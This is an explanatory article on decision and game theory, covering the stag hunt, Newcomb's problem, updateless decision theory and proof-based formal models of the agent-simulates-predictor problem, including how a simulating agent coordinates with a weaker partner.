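# Coordination when one agent can simulate the other: the agent-simulates-predictor problem in stag hunts and related games

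## The stag hunt, the symmetry argument and updateless choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. Game theory extends this to cases where the result also depends on what other agents choose. The agent-simulates-predictor problem belongs to both fields, and arises when one agent has enough computing power to run another agent's decision procedure and so learn, before choosing, what the other will do. In some games, this knowledge leaves the more powerful agent worse off. Much of the work on the problem comes from contributors to the online forum LessWrong and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. The agents in this work are usually computer programs, because a program's code determines what it will do and another program can, in principle, run that code to find out.

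### Two hunters

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *A Discourse on Inequality*. In it, a group of men are hunting a deer, and each knows he must stay at his post, but a man who sees a hare pass within reach will go after it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, reduces the story to two hunters who each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

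| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter hunts stag** | 4 for the hunter, 4 for the partner | 0 for the hunter, 3 for the partner |
| **Hunter hunts hare** | 3 for the hunter, 0 for the partner | 3 for the hunter, 3 for the partner |

If the partner hunts stag, a hunter gets 4 from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is the best response. If the partner hunts hare, the hunter gets 0 from stag and 3 from hare, so hare is the best response. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, or outcomes in which neither hunter could do better by switching alone: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare.

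Which equilibrium a hunter should aim for depends on the probability *p* that the partner hunts stag. Stag pays 4*p* on average and hare pays 3, so stag is worth choosing only when *p* is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and does better with hare. Skyrms therefore calls the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, meaning that it is the safer one when each player is unsure of the other. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because it pays both players more than any other outcome.

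The same threshold applies when the more successful way of hunting spreads through a population, as in Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004). Stag hunters take over if they start as more than 75 per cent of the population, and hare hunters take over if stag hunters start below that share. People in laboratories are less cautious than this threshold would suggest. In a series of experiments Skyrms reports, stag was the most common choice in the first round, and groups then drifted to all stag or all hare depending on how they had begun.

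Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain why standard game theory cannot show that two rational hunters will pick the equilibrium that is better for both. Each hunter has reason to hunt stag only if the other will probably do so, so the reasoning is circular and gives neither of them a reason to hunt stag. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined risk dominance, tried adding an axiom that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. They regarded this as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up.

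An argument by Robert Aumann about promises changed his mind. In Aumann's version of the game, a hare hunter gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 if the partner also hunts hare, so each player wants the partner to hunt stag, even when planning to hunt hare. A promise to hunt stag therefore conveys no information. The argument has less force with Skyrms's payoffs, where a hare hunter gets 3 either way and gains nothing by misleading the partner. But a hunter who cannot talk to the partner still faces the circular reasoning.

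### The symmetry argument

Suppose now that the two hunters are copies of one deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. They receive the same input, and each knows all this. They must then make the same choice, so either both hunt stag and get 4 each, or both hunt hare and get 3 each. Each program should therefore hunt stag. This is the symmetry argument. It avoids the circularity because each program knows that its partner will reach the same conclusion, and so doesn't need a prior estimate that the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to cooperate.

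Philosophers reasoned this way well before anyone applied the idea to programs. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe in two halves, with an exact double of himself in the other half. He wrote that if he wanted a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone appropriately on his own side. He called this "quasi-causing". No influence passes between the halves, but the double cannot fail to do the same as he does, so quasi-causing is as good as causation for getting things done.

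The argument is more contentious in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider this game between two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical. By symmetry, either both get 2 or both get 1, so the agents should cooperate.

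Causal decision theorists reject this. They hold that an agent should judge an act by what it causes, and neither player's act causes the other's. The partner will cooperate with some probability *p*, which the agent's choice cannot alter. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*p*. Defecting yields 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 if not, for an expected payoff of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defection is therefore better by exactly 1 for every value of *p*, even though the partner is a copy. According to Gold and Colman, the underlying objection is that someone who reasons from similarity mistakes correlation for causation. An agent's own defection may be a sign that the partner will defect too, but cooperating would not have prevented the partner's defection. Gold and Colman add that most decision theorists side with this view.

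Soares and Fallenstein answer that the two acts are logically connected even though neither causes the other. The causal calculation holds the partner's act fixed while varying the agent's, so it gives weight to impossible cases in which one program, run twice on the same input, produces two different outputs. They also point to an instability in causal decision theory. An agent that follows the theory, and knows that someone is about to copy it and set it against the copy, will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the rewriting causes both later players to cooperate and earns 2 instead of 1. If the same agent can rewrite itself only after the copying, it will leave itself unchanged and defect, even though its preferences are the same. This does not refute the causal theorist, who can reply that the agent really has lost its influence over the other player once the copy exists. But an agent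 designer who expects such games has grounds, by the causal theorist's own standard, to build something other than a causal reasoner.

The argument does not need perfect copies either. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches the agent's choice 90 per cent of the time and makes the opposite choice otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating against such an opponent earns 1.8 on average and defecting earns 1.2. The two earn the same when the opponent matches 75 per cent of the time. The break-even point in the stag hunt is also 75 per cent for a hunter whose partner matches with a fixed probability.

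The objection is much weaker in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. A causal reasoner compares 4*p* with 3 and hunts stag when *p* is above 3/4, so it disagrees with the symmetry argument only about what can justify confidence in the partner. If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a player who took the partner's cooperation as fixed would defect and get 3.

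### Newcomb's problem

The standard test of these disagreements is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor is an alien called Omega. The agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega, an excellent predictor, has already left. It put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

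A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the million is already there or already absent, and in either case both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The argument for taking only the opaque box is based on the predictor's record: agents who take one box nearly always find the million, and agents who take two nearly always find the opaque box empty. If the prediction is right 99 per cent of the time whichever choice the agent makes, the expected value is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. The expected values are equal at an accuracy of 50.05 per cent, only slightly better than a coin toss.

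The link with the two hunters is easiest to see if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent's decision procedure. The agent and the copy are then related in the same way as the identical programs. If the procedure returns "one box", it does so in both places, and the million is there. Omega can predict this way only if it has enough computing power to run the agent. Agent simulates predictor (ASP) is Newcomb's problem with the advantage in computing power reversed, so the agent can run the predictor instead.

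### Choosing a policy

An agent that others can predict may do badly by choosing the best act at each moment. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with blackmail. A software agent has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher who can predict it perfectly has written a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only when confident of being paid. An agent that chooses the best act after the release will pay, because it would lose more by refusing. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent would refuse to pay, the researcher would foresee that too and would not release it.

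The second agent's policy protects it. A policy is a rule for what to do given each thing the agent might observe or compute. According to updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that looks best from before it learned anything. Even after learning that the virus is loose, the agent asks which policy does best across all the situations it might have been in, rather than what is best given the news. It then does what that policy prescribes for the situation it is in.

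Dai (2009) gave the first version, now usually called UDT 1.0, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He describes the agent as a program S that receives an input X, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The agent considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X, including what would happen in any other program that runs S or something logically equivalent to it. So in the prisoner's dilemma between copies, returning "cooperate" counts as making both players cooperate.

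McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. For each possible output the agent computes

EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest total. E stands for a possible history of the programs that the agent cares about, U(E) for how much the agent values that history, and M(X, Y, E) for the probability of the history if the agent returns Y on X. The sum runs over all the histories.

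UDT 1.0 picks an output for one input at a time. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, evaluates complete rules. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

then selects the best mapping and returns whatever it assigns to the input received.

The change matters when one agent acts in several places with different information. Suppose an agent plays the stag hunt against itself from two rooms, numbered 1 and 2 on their walls, and wants to maximize the total payoff. The code is the same in both rooms but the input is different, so the outputs may differ. Under UDT 1.0, the agent in room 1 has to estimate what it will do in room 2. If it treats that choice as independent and gives stag a probability below 3/8, hare has the higher expected total. The same estimate in room 2 also leads to hare, so the agent gets 6 instead of the possible 8. Under UDT 1.1, the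 agent compares all four mappings from rooms to actions. Stag in both rooms totals 8, hare in both totals 6, and either mixture totals 3. It selects stag in both rooms and carries out its part in each. Demski (2019) describes this in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, saying that UDT 1.1 ensures an agent can "hunt stag with itself".

The symmetry argument alone would not produce coordination in every game. If the two rooms paid $10 each for different choices and nothing for matching ones, an agent that assumed its other self must choose alike would see no way to win. It could win with a mapping that assigns one choice to room 1 and the other to room 2. UDT 1.1 lets an agent choose its own mapping, but not that of a partner that runs a different program.

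All these calculations require probabilities for what programs will output, but the theory does not explain how to assign them. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. A reasoner can know a program's full code and the laws of logic and still not know what the program returns. Dai left the treatment of logical uncertainty as an open problem and assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the probabilities. Demski observes that thinking longer is a form of updating for such an agent, which leaves it unclear whether an updateless agent should also decline to treat computed facts as fixed, a stance known as logical updatelessness.

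Neither of the two identical hunters could know its partner's output before producing its own. If one hunter instead has a different program and far more computing power, it can simulate its partner and learn whether the partner will choose stag or hare before making its own choice. The partner, the weaker agent, cannot simulate the stronger one. The stronger agent therefore knows the *p* in the causal theorist's sum, which the symmetry argument did not use, and its value is either 0 or 1. Does the symmetry argument still apply when one player can compute the other's choice?

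## Newcomb's problem with a predictor weaker than the agent

In the simplest version of this question, only the agent has anything to win. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed this version, called agent simulates predictor, on a decision theory mailing list in April 2010. He had distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, published Drescher's problem with a formal model on LessWrong on 19 May 2011. His earlier post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* concerned agents that prove theorems about their own program. LessWrong's index page for the subject, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, lists his 2011 post and seven others.

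Drescher's predictor has only a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, and it does not run the agent. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor in full. The boxes and the money are the same as before.

The agent begins by running the predictor, and so learns whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whether the opaque box is full ($1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 rather than nothing), so the agent takes both. The predictor cannot follow the agent's simulation step by step, but it knows that the agent will learn what is in the box and take both boxes either way. It therefore predicts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The simulation and the prediction are both correct, and the agent leaves with $1,000. A less powerful agent that could not run the predictor, and that took one box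 because agents who do so find the million, would have left with $1,000,000.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces the dilemma in the standard problem to a conflict between dominance, which favours taking both boxes because they pay more whether or not the opaque box is full, and expected utility, which favours taking one. Once the agent has simulated the predictor and knows the prediction, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0 or 1, whichever action the agent considers. Expected utility then agrees with dominance, since taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

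*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) gives a familiar argument for taking one box if the predictor works by simulating the person's thoughts. The person deliberating might be the simulated one, and taking one box would then cause the predictor to put the million in the real box. This argument does not apply to Drescher's predictor, which does not simulate the agent. Its prediction still depends on the agent's decision procedure, because the predictor reasoned about that procedure, but the agent ignores this dependence in its calculation.

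### Agents that choose by proof

Drescher's argument is informal and leaves open whether two actual programs could each, in some sense, know what the other will do. The formal models address this question using programs that search for proofs. A() is the agent's output, with 1 for one box and 2 for two boxes, and U() is the payoff. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if A() = 1, then U() = $1,000,000" and takes the action with the best proved payoff.

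*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows how an agent with a halting oracle handles the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The oracle is an imaginary device that reports at once whether a given program ever stops, and hence whether a given statement has a proof. In this model the payoff program, U, runs the agent's code to decide whether to fill the box. U's code alone is therefore enough to prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

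In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so if the agent could prove that it will not take one box, it could also prove that taking one box pays $42, or any other sum. The model blocks these spurious proofs with a preliminary rule that makes the agent take any action it proves it will not take. Suppose the proof system did prove "if A() = 1, then U() = $42". Combined with the correct payoff of $1,000,000, this would prove that A() is not 1. The agent would then return 1, so the system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it contains no such proof.

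The agent and the predictor in the ASP problem need different abilities. In 2015 the LessWrong contributor orthonormal posted a pair of proofs that supply these abilities by using two systems of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, can verify step by step any computation that finishes. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is stronger. It proves everything about numbers that PA does, and also proves that PA is sound. PA cannot prove its own soundness, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove even the weaker claim that it is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction.

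Both proofs rely on one lemma. Take a program A() that returns either 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that the program stops within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof, with a length of about log N, of this statement:

A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1.

The right-to-left direction follows from the soundness of PA. If PA proves that the program returns 1, then the program does return 1, and ZFC can prove this implication once for all programs. The left-to-right direction follows from the time limit. If the program returns 1 within N steps, the whole run can be written out as a proof in PA that it does.

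PA's proof is much longer than ZFC's because it has to describe the state of the machine at every step, which makes it at least as long as the run. A commenter pointed out that it is longer than the post had estimated, because each line must also describe the contents of the machine's memory, but its length probably still grows only polynomially with N. The ZFC proof shows that PA could write out the run, without writing it out itself, so the ZFC proof takes only about as much room as writing down the number N. ZFC can therefore prove in a few lines a general fact about what PA would find after a very long search.

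### The agent has better axioms and less time

In the first arrangement, Omega searches through all proofs in PA until it finds one that the agent takes one box or one that the agent takes both. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. It leaves the box empty if it finds a proof that the agent takes both, or if it finds neither proof.

The agent searches the ZFC proofs of length up to N in up to four passes. On the first pass it looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, on the second for $1,000,000, on the third for $1,000, and on the fourth for $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, and if it finds none it takes two boxes.

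If ZFC is consistent, the first pass finds nothing. If the agent did find a proof that two boxes pay $1,001,000, it would take two boxes. PA could prove this from the run, so Omega would have predicted it and left the opaque box empty, and the payoff would be $1,000. ZFC could prove all of this too, so it would prove two different payoffs for the same act, which is a contradiction. A proof that one box pays $1,001,000 would also lead to a contradiction, because one box never pays more than $1,000,000.

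The second pass succeeds. The lemma gives a short ZFC proof that if the agent takes one box, PA proves that it does. Omega would find the PA proof and fill the box, so taking one box pays $1,000,000. For a large enough N, the agent finds this argument within its limit and takes one box. The agent's search is finite, so a PA proof can trace the run. Omega finds this proof and fills the box.

The agent gets the million without running Omega's search, which could take far longer than its own. It relies instead on the general facts that PA is sound and that Omega will search for long enough, so the post calls the arrangement "agent trusts predictor".

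### The predictor has better axioms and less time

If the proof systems are swapped, Omega searches ZFC, but only for proofs up to length N, and the agent makes its passes through all the proofs in PA. The agent's unlimited search requires a halting oracle, but a finite version also works if the agent's limit is much higher than Omega's.

This time the lemma applies to Omega's program, which has the time limit. ZFC has a short proof that Omega predicts one box if and only if PA proves that it does. Omega can then reason about the agent as follows.

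Suppose Omega predicts that the agent will take one box. PA can verify Omega's computation, so PA proves that the opaque box is full and that taking both boxes therefore pays $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof on its first pass and takes both boxes.

If Omega instead predicts that the agent will take both boxes, PA proves that the opaque box is empty and that taking both boxes yields $1,000. PA does not prove that any action yields more, because the agent would then take that action and not get the money, which would make PA unsound. The agent therefore reaches the pass for $1,000 and takes both boxes.

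The agent takes both boxes under either assumption. The argument for this is short in ZFC, so Omega finds it within its limit. Omega therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

| Arrangement | Agent's proof search | Omega's proof search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent trusts predictor** | ZFC, up to length N | PA, no limit | One box, $1,000,000 |
| **Agent simulates predictor** | PA, no limit | ZFC, up to length N | Two boxes, $1,000 |

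The second proof follows Drescher's argument almost line by line, and Slepnev's 2011 model has much the same structure. The predictor is weaker than the agent in that it has less computing time, but it has more axioms, which let it prove what the agent will do without following the agent's computation. A predictor with less computing time and fewer axioms than the agent might find no proof about the agent at all. Omega's rule would then leave the box empty by default, and the agent would lose because the predictor failed to predict its choice, rather than because it predicted correctly.

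A later version, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, replaces the limits on proof length with two levels of oracle. One side uses ZFC and an ordinary halting oracle. The other uses PA, supplemented with every true statement that some easily checked property holds of all numbers, and a second-level oracle, which can answer halting questions about programs that consult a halting oracle. As in the finite version, the agent takes one box when it has ZFC and the weaker oracle, and two boxes when it has the supplemented PA and the stronger one. So the failure is not an artifact of how the finite version counts proof length.

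### A predictor that runs out of time

The limited predictor problem is a simpler problem related to ASP. The predictor runs the agent for N steps instead of trying to prove what it will do. If the agent has not finished by then, the predictor assumes it will take two boxes, so an agent can fail just by thinking for too long.

An agent with a halting oracle does well and takes one box whenever N is large enough. The oracle does all the difficult computation instantly, so the agent's run is provably short, and the agent can prove that the predictor will finish simulating it.

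Without an oracle, the outcome depends on how compactly the predictor's code can express N. If N is a large random number, no short formula defines it, so the predictor's code must contain about log N binary digits to state it. Any proof about the payoff must include that code, so it is at least as long. There are more than N strings of that length, so an agent that checks possible proofs one by one needs more than N steps to find the right one, and by then the predictor has stopped observing the agent. If N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents, the proof can also be short, and a suitably written agent finds it in time.

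That agent also reasons about its own running time. It looks for a proof of the form "if I take one box and stop within n steps, I get $1,000,000", then does both. A program's running time, like its output, is a consequence of its code, so a designer can have the agent choose both. Slepnev's proof-searching agent for ASP does not choose its running time. A commenter suggested letting proofs refer to their own length, so that the agent could see that a long proof would earn it only $1,000 and prefer a short one. Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory to do this automatically, but that his formalization did not.

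### Whether the problem is fair

No agent can do well in every possible decision problem. A perverse judge could fine every agent except those that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and losing money to this judge would not show poor reasoning. Such judges are discussed in the paper that introduced functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. The paper argues that Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides.

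The defence is harder to extend to ASP. In *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, the LessWrong contributor Chris_Leong points out that the predictor can foresee only agents below a certain complexity. Two agents might both take one box, one after a brief argument and the other after a long computation that the predictor cannot follow, and the predictor would fill the box for the first but perhaps not for the second. Slepnev agreed that ASP does not seem fair in spirit. He had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT, using single-player game trees, programs with a halting oracle and formulas of provability logic, and ASP fits none of them. He knew of no such class for ordinary programs without oracles.

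Still, ASP is much closer to Newcomb's problem than to the alphabetical judge. An agent that maximizes its payoff can satisfy that judge only by giving up maximizing. In the proof-based model of ASP, Omega does not penalize simulation itself. Consider a program that runs Omega, discards the answer and takes one box. ZFC has a short proof that this program returns 1, so Omega fills the box. The agent loses only if it uses the simulation to choose and takes two boxes whatever the simulation shows. The objection is stronger in the limited predictor problem, where a long run hurts the agent even if it ignores what it computed.

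Another reply in the same discussion was that the label doesn't matter. ASP was meant to capture something about bargaining, including a game of dividing ten dollars in which the more powerful predictor gets the smaller share. Real agents do face bargaining situations. If some decision theory could handle ASP without doing worse elsewhere, there would be little reason to define a class of problems that excludes it. Chris_Leong suspected that no theory could do this, and that doing well on ASP would mean doing badly on other problems. The reply was that an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faced and then apply the theory suited to it. This is plausible, but working that out is itself a computation, and in ASP the agent can do worse by computing too much before it commits.

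A third contributor imagines a long series of ASP problems in which both sides know the results of all earlier rounds. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them by learning from statements already settled. If an agent keeps taking one box, the predictor learns to expect it, whatever the agent's code looks like. The reward then depends only on the agent's policy, so the series is fair by the standard of the FDT paper. This is a good answer for an agent with a record, but it doesn't cover a single encounter, where the predictor must be right the first time and the agent needs some reason to believe that it will be. An agent with far more computing power could compute the prediction and do the opposite, so the predictor cannot be reliable against every agent.

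Chris_Leong did not deny that the problem was worth studying. Calling it unfair means that losing in ASP is weaker evidence against a decision theory than losing in Newcomb's problem. But that is no reason for the agent to take two boxes, and a designer who expected such predictors would still want to build an agent that gets the million.

### Whether the agent should trust the predictor

A more technical defence of two-boxing is that the losing agent cannot prove that Omega's prediction method is reliable. The agent reasons in PA, while Omega reasons in ZFC. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so as far as the agent can prove, Omega's system might contain a contradiction and Omega might predict anything. According to this defence, the agent therefore has no good reason to give up a certain $1,000. The agent that won in the first arrangement could prove that Omega's system was sound,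 since ZFC proves that PA is sound.

Omega has axioms that let it work out the agent's reasoning, but the agent has no comparable axioms for working out Omega's. Giving each side an axiom that the other is consistent would not remove this asymmetry. Each system could then prove its own consistency by way of the other, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem both would be inconsistent.

The defence explains why the agent cannot prove that one-boxing would pay, but not why it proves the particular statements it does. With the box empty, PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = $0" but not "if A() = 1, then U() = $1,000,000". Both statements are trivially true because the agent does not take one box. If the agent merely didn't know how Omega would respond to one-boxing, we might expect it to prove neither. If it had established that it would not take one box, it would prove both. Instead, it proves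 only the statement that makes one-boxing look worthless, and acts on it.

In another variant, the agent is just as ignorant but wins. Omega reasons in PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent, and fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent still reasons in plain PA, but has much less time than Omega. It can argue that if it takes one box, its short run will supply a proof of this, which Omega has time to find, and Omega will then fill the box. The agent needs to know only that this proof will exist and that Omega will find it, not whether Omega's axioms are consistent. It finds no proof of a higher payoff in the time it has, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

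An agent with this little time wins even though it cannot trust Omega's axioms. If it searched for long enough, it would compute the contents of the box and lose. The lack of trust is therefore not enough to explain the loss. Stopping early is not a general remedy, because an agent that always did so would do badly on problems where longer thought helps. Policy selection, which chooses a policy after a short computation and keeps to it afterwards, is meant to avoid that difficulty.

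### Whether the simulation settles the agent's choice

Some readers of Slepnev's post thought the puzzle contradicted itself. We work out what the predictor does by assuming that it correctly foresees the agent's choice, but we work out what the agent does by assuming that the prediction would be the same whatever the agent chose. These readers didn't see how the prediction could both track the choice and be independent of it.

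The actual events are consistent. The predictor predicts two boxes, the agent takes two boxes, and the simulation accurately shows an empty box. The conflict is over what would have happened if the agent had taken one box. The agent answers this by holding the prediction fixed, as the causal theorist does in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. An agent built to follow UDT agrees with the causal theorist here because it has computed the prediction, which it would otherwise have treated as depending on its decision.

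A better version of the complaint is that the agent does not learn what it will do by learning the prediction. It has run a program that contains an accurate description of itself, but it may not have finished deliberating. If the simulation did show that it had already decided, then the decision that mattered came earlier, when its decision procedure took the form that the predictor reasoned about. The question of what it should have decided at that point looks like the standard Newcomb's problem again, where the answer is to take one box.

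The first half of this is correct, and it holds in the formal model. The agent that searches for proofs in PA never deduces its own action from Omega's prediction, because it would need to prove that Omega is accurate, which PA cannot do. Instead, the agent works out a payoff for each action and compares them, as any deliberating agent would.

The second half suggests treating the simulation as if it made the opaque box transparent. The agent can then choose among four policies, each specifying whether to take one box or both if the opaque box is full and if it is empty.

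| Policy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **One box either way** | $1,000,000 |
| **Two boxes either way** | $1,000 |
| **One box if full, two if empty** | $1,000,000 or $1,000, depending on the prediction |
| **Two boxes if full, one if empty** | $1,001,000 or $0, depending on the prediction |

The first two rows assume that the predictor is right about an agent that always does the same thing. Only the last policy could earn more than always taking one box. Let *y* be the probability that the predictor fills the box for an agent with that policy. The agent then earns $1,001,000 × *y* on average, which is more than $1,000,000 only if *y* is above 1000/1001, or about 99.9 per cent. But the agent always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts, so no prediction about it can be correct. Omega, searching for proofs in ZFC, would find none either way and would leave the box empty, so *y* would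 be zero. Always taking one box is therefore the best policy.

Slepnev replied that a diagram of this kind leaves logical uncertainty unspecified. The table is right about which policy earns most, but treating a computed fact as an observation needs justification. UDT as Dai formulated it does not treat computed facts this way. The mappings in UDT 1.1 take only memories and sensory data as inputs, and in ASP these are the same whether the box is full or empty. The agent finds out which by calculating, after the input has arrived. UDT 1.1 therefore cannot represent the four policies in the table as separate mappings. It has one input and two possible outputs, which it compares after computing the prediction.

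## A stag hunt in which one player can simulate the other

In a stag hunt, the simulating player's best choice depends on what its simulation shows, unlike in Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, where the agent takes both boxes regardless. The simulated player also has a payoff of its own, unlike the predictor.

The stronger agent is A and the weaker agent is B. They run different programs and meet once. Under Skyrms's payoffs, each gets 4 if both hunt stag, a player who hunts hare gets 3, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. A runs B's program to the end, learns what B will choose, and then makes its own choice. A matches B, because the best response to either choice is to make the same one.

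A cannot reach this choice by the symmetry argument, which works only if both hunters run the same program. If their programs differ, A could hunt hare while B hunts stag without contradiction, so Soares and Fallenstein's complaint about impossible cases does not apply. If A treats B's computed choice as settled, it has no reason to think that hunting stag would make B do the same.

Whenever A simulates B, the two hunters still make the same choice, because a mismatch gives A a lower payoff. B's choice determines whether they hunt stag or hare. That choice is logically earlier because A can take it into account, so B is the leader and A the follower even if A sets out first. Without the symmetry argument, whether both hunt stag depends on what B expects A to do, and B cannot simulate A to find out. The calculations below for three kinds of B follow from Skyrms's payoffs and do not come from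 a published analysis.

### A partner that knows A will match it

Suppose B knows that A will simulate it and then choose the action with the highest payoff for A. B can tell from the payoffs that A will match its choice, so it doesn't need to run A's program. B will get 4 if it hunts stag and 3 if it hunts hare, so it hunts stag. A does the same, and both get 4, as two identical hunters would.

This takes less agreement between the players than the ordinary stag hunt, because only B has to choose stag without first seeing what its partner will do. Even if A is a causal decision theorist with no interest in symmetry or mutual benefit, it will hunt stag once it knows that B will.

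Simulation also avoids Aumann's difficulty with promises, because A has computed B's choice and does not have to rely on a promise from B.

The order of events can still keep some kinds of B, such as a causal decision theorist, from hunting stag. Suppose A runs the simulation on Monday and sets out at once, and B chooses on Tuesday. B will regard A's choice as already made and hunt stag only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that A did. But A hunted stag only if B was going to, so B's estimate of A's choice depends on B's prediction of its own. If B expects to hunt hare, it will conclude that A is hunting hare, which makes hare B's best response. An expectation of hunting stag confirms itself in the same way, so B's reasoning about itself is circular, as the two players' reasoning about each other is in the ordinary stag hunt.

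B avoids the circle if it treats A's choice as depending on its own, as FDT recommends. If B follows causal decision theory, it can still avoid the circle in two ways. It may reason that it could be the copy that A is running on Monday, in which case choosing stag would cause A to hunt stag. Or, if B's designer picks its program before Monday, the designer can use ordinary causal reasoning to see that a program that hunts stag will earn 4 and one that hunts hare will earn 3.

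### A partner that is unsure whether A will match it

B may not know whether A has enough computing power, or whether A will bother to use it. Let *q* be the probability that B gives to A's simulating and matching it. If A does not simulate, B thinks A will hunt stag with probability *r*. When B hunts stag, A therefore joins in with probability

*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*

and B's average payoff is four times this. Hare pays 3 regardless. Stag is worth choosing only if *q* + (1 − *q*)*r* is above 3/4, which is the old threshold with a new way of meeting it.

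If *r* = 1/2, a non-simulating A is equally likely to hunt either animal. When *q* is 0.4, the chance that A will join B in hunting stag is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Stag is then worth 2.8 to B, less than the 3 from hare, so B hunts hare. When *q* is 0.6, the chance is 0.8 and stag is worth 3.2, so B hunts stag. For *r* below 3/4, B prefers stag when *q* exceeds (3/4 − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

| Chance that A hunts stag if it does not simulate (*r*) | Chance of being matched that B needs (*q*) |
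|---|---|
| **0** | above 0.75 |
| **0.25** | above 0.67 |
| **0.5** | above 0.5 |
| **0.6** | above 0.375 |
| **0.7** | above 0.17 |
| **0.75** | above 0 |
| **More than 0.75** | none |

The possibility of simulation never makes stag less attractive to B, since *q* + (1 − *q*)*r* is at least as large as *r*. If B would hunt stag with an ordinary partner, it will also do so with one that might be simulating it. If B would otherwise hunt hare, even a modest chance of simulation may be enough to make it switch to stag.

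When *q* is above 3/4, B hunts stag even if it is certain that a non-simulating A would hunt hare. If A knows how confident B is, A can work out B's choice without simulating it and hunt stag too. Below 3/4, B still has to estimate what a non-simulating A would do, so the original problem remains for that case.

### A partner whose forecast of A is hare

Now suppose that B tries to predict A directly but has far too little computing power to do it well. It uses a crude model in which A thinks B is equally likely to hunt either animal. An agent with that belief would hunt hare, so B predicts that A will hunt hare. B's best response is to hunt hare too. A simulates B, learns this, and also hunts hare, so both get 3.

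Adding layers to the forecast doesn't help. If B assumes that A has already reasoned this way about B, B predicts that A will expect hare and hunt hare, so B hunts hare too. The same happens at every further layer. A chain of best responses in this game leads to stag only if it starts with a hunter who is more than 75 per cent likely to hunt stag.

B correctly predicts that A will hunt hare, but is wrong about what A would have done if B had chosen stag. B assumes that A's choice is independent of its own, when A was going to copy it. Playing many rounds would not necessarily correct the mistake, because B would see A hunt hare every time and take this as confirmation. B could discover the mistake by choosing stag once. It would expect to lose 3 by doing so, but would gain 1.

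A can't fix this with more computing power. It can trace B's forecast line by line and find the exact error, but B will still hunt hare, so A will get 3 if it hunts hare and 0 if it hunts stag. A might have done better by committing to hunt stag before simulating B, provided that B's forecast could detect the commitment. A partner that searched for proofs about A, instead of using a crude model, might also have found a better answer.

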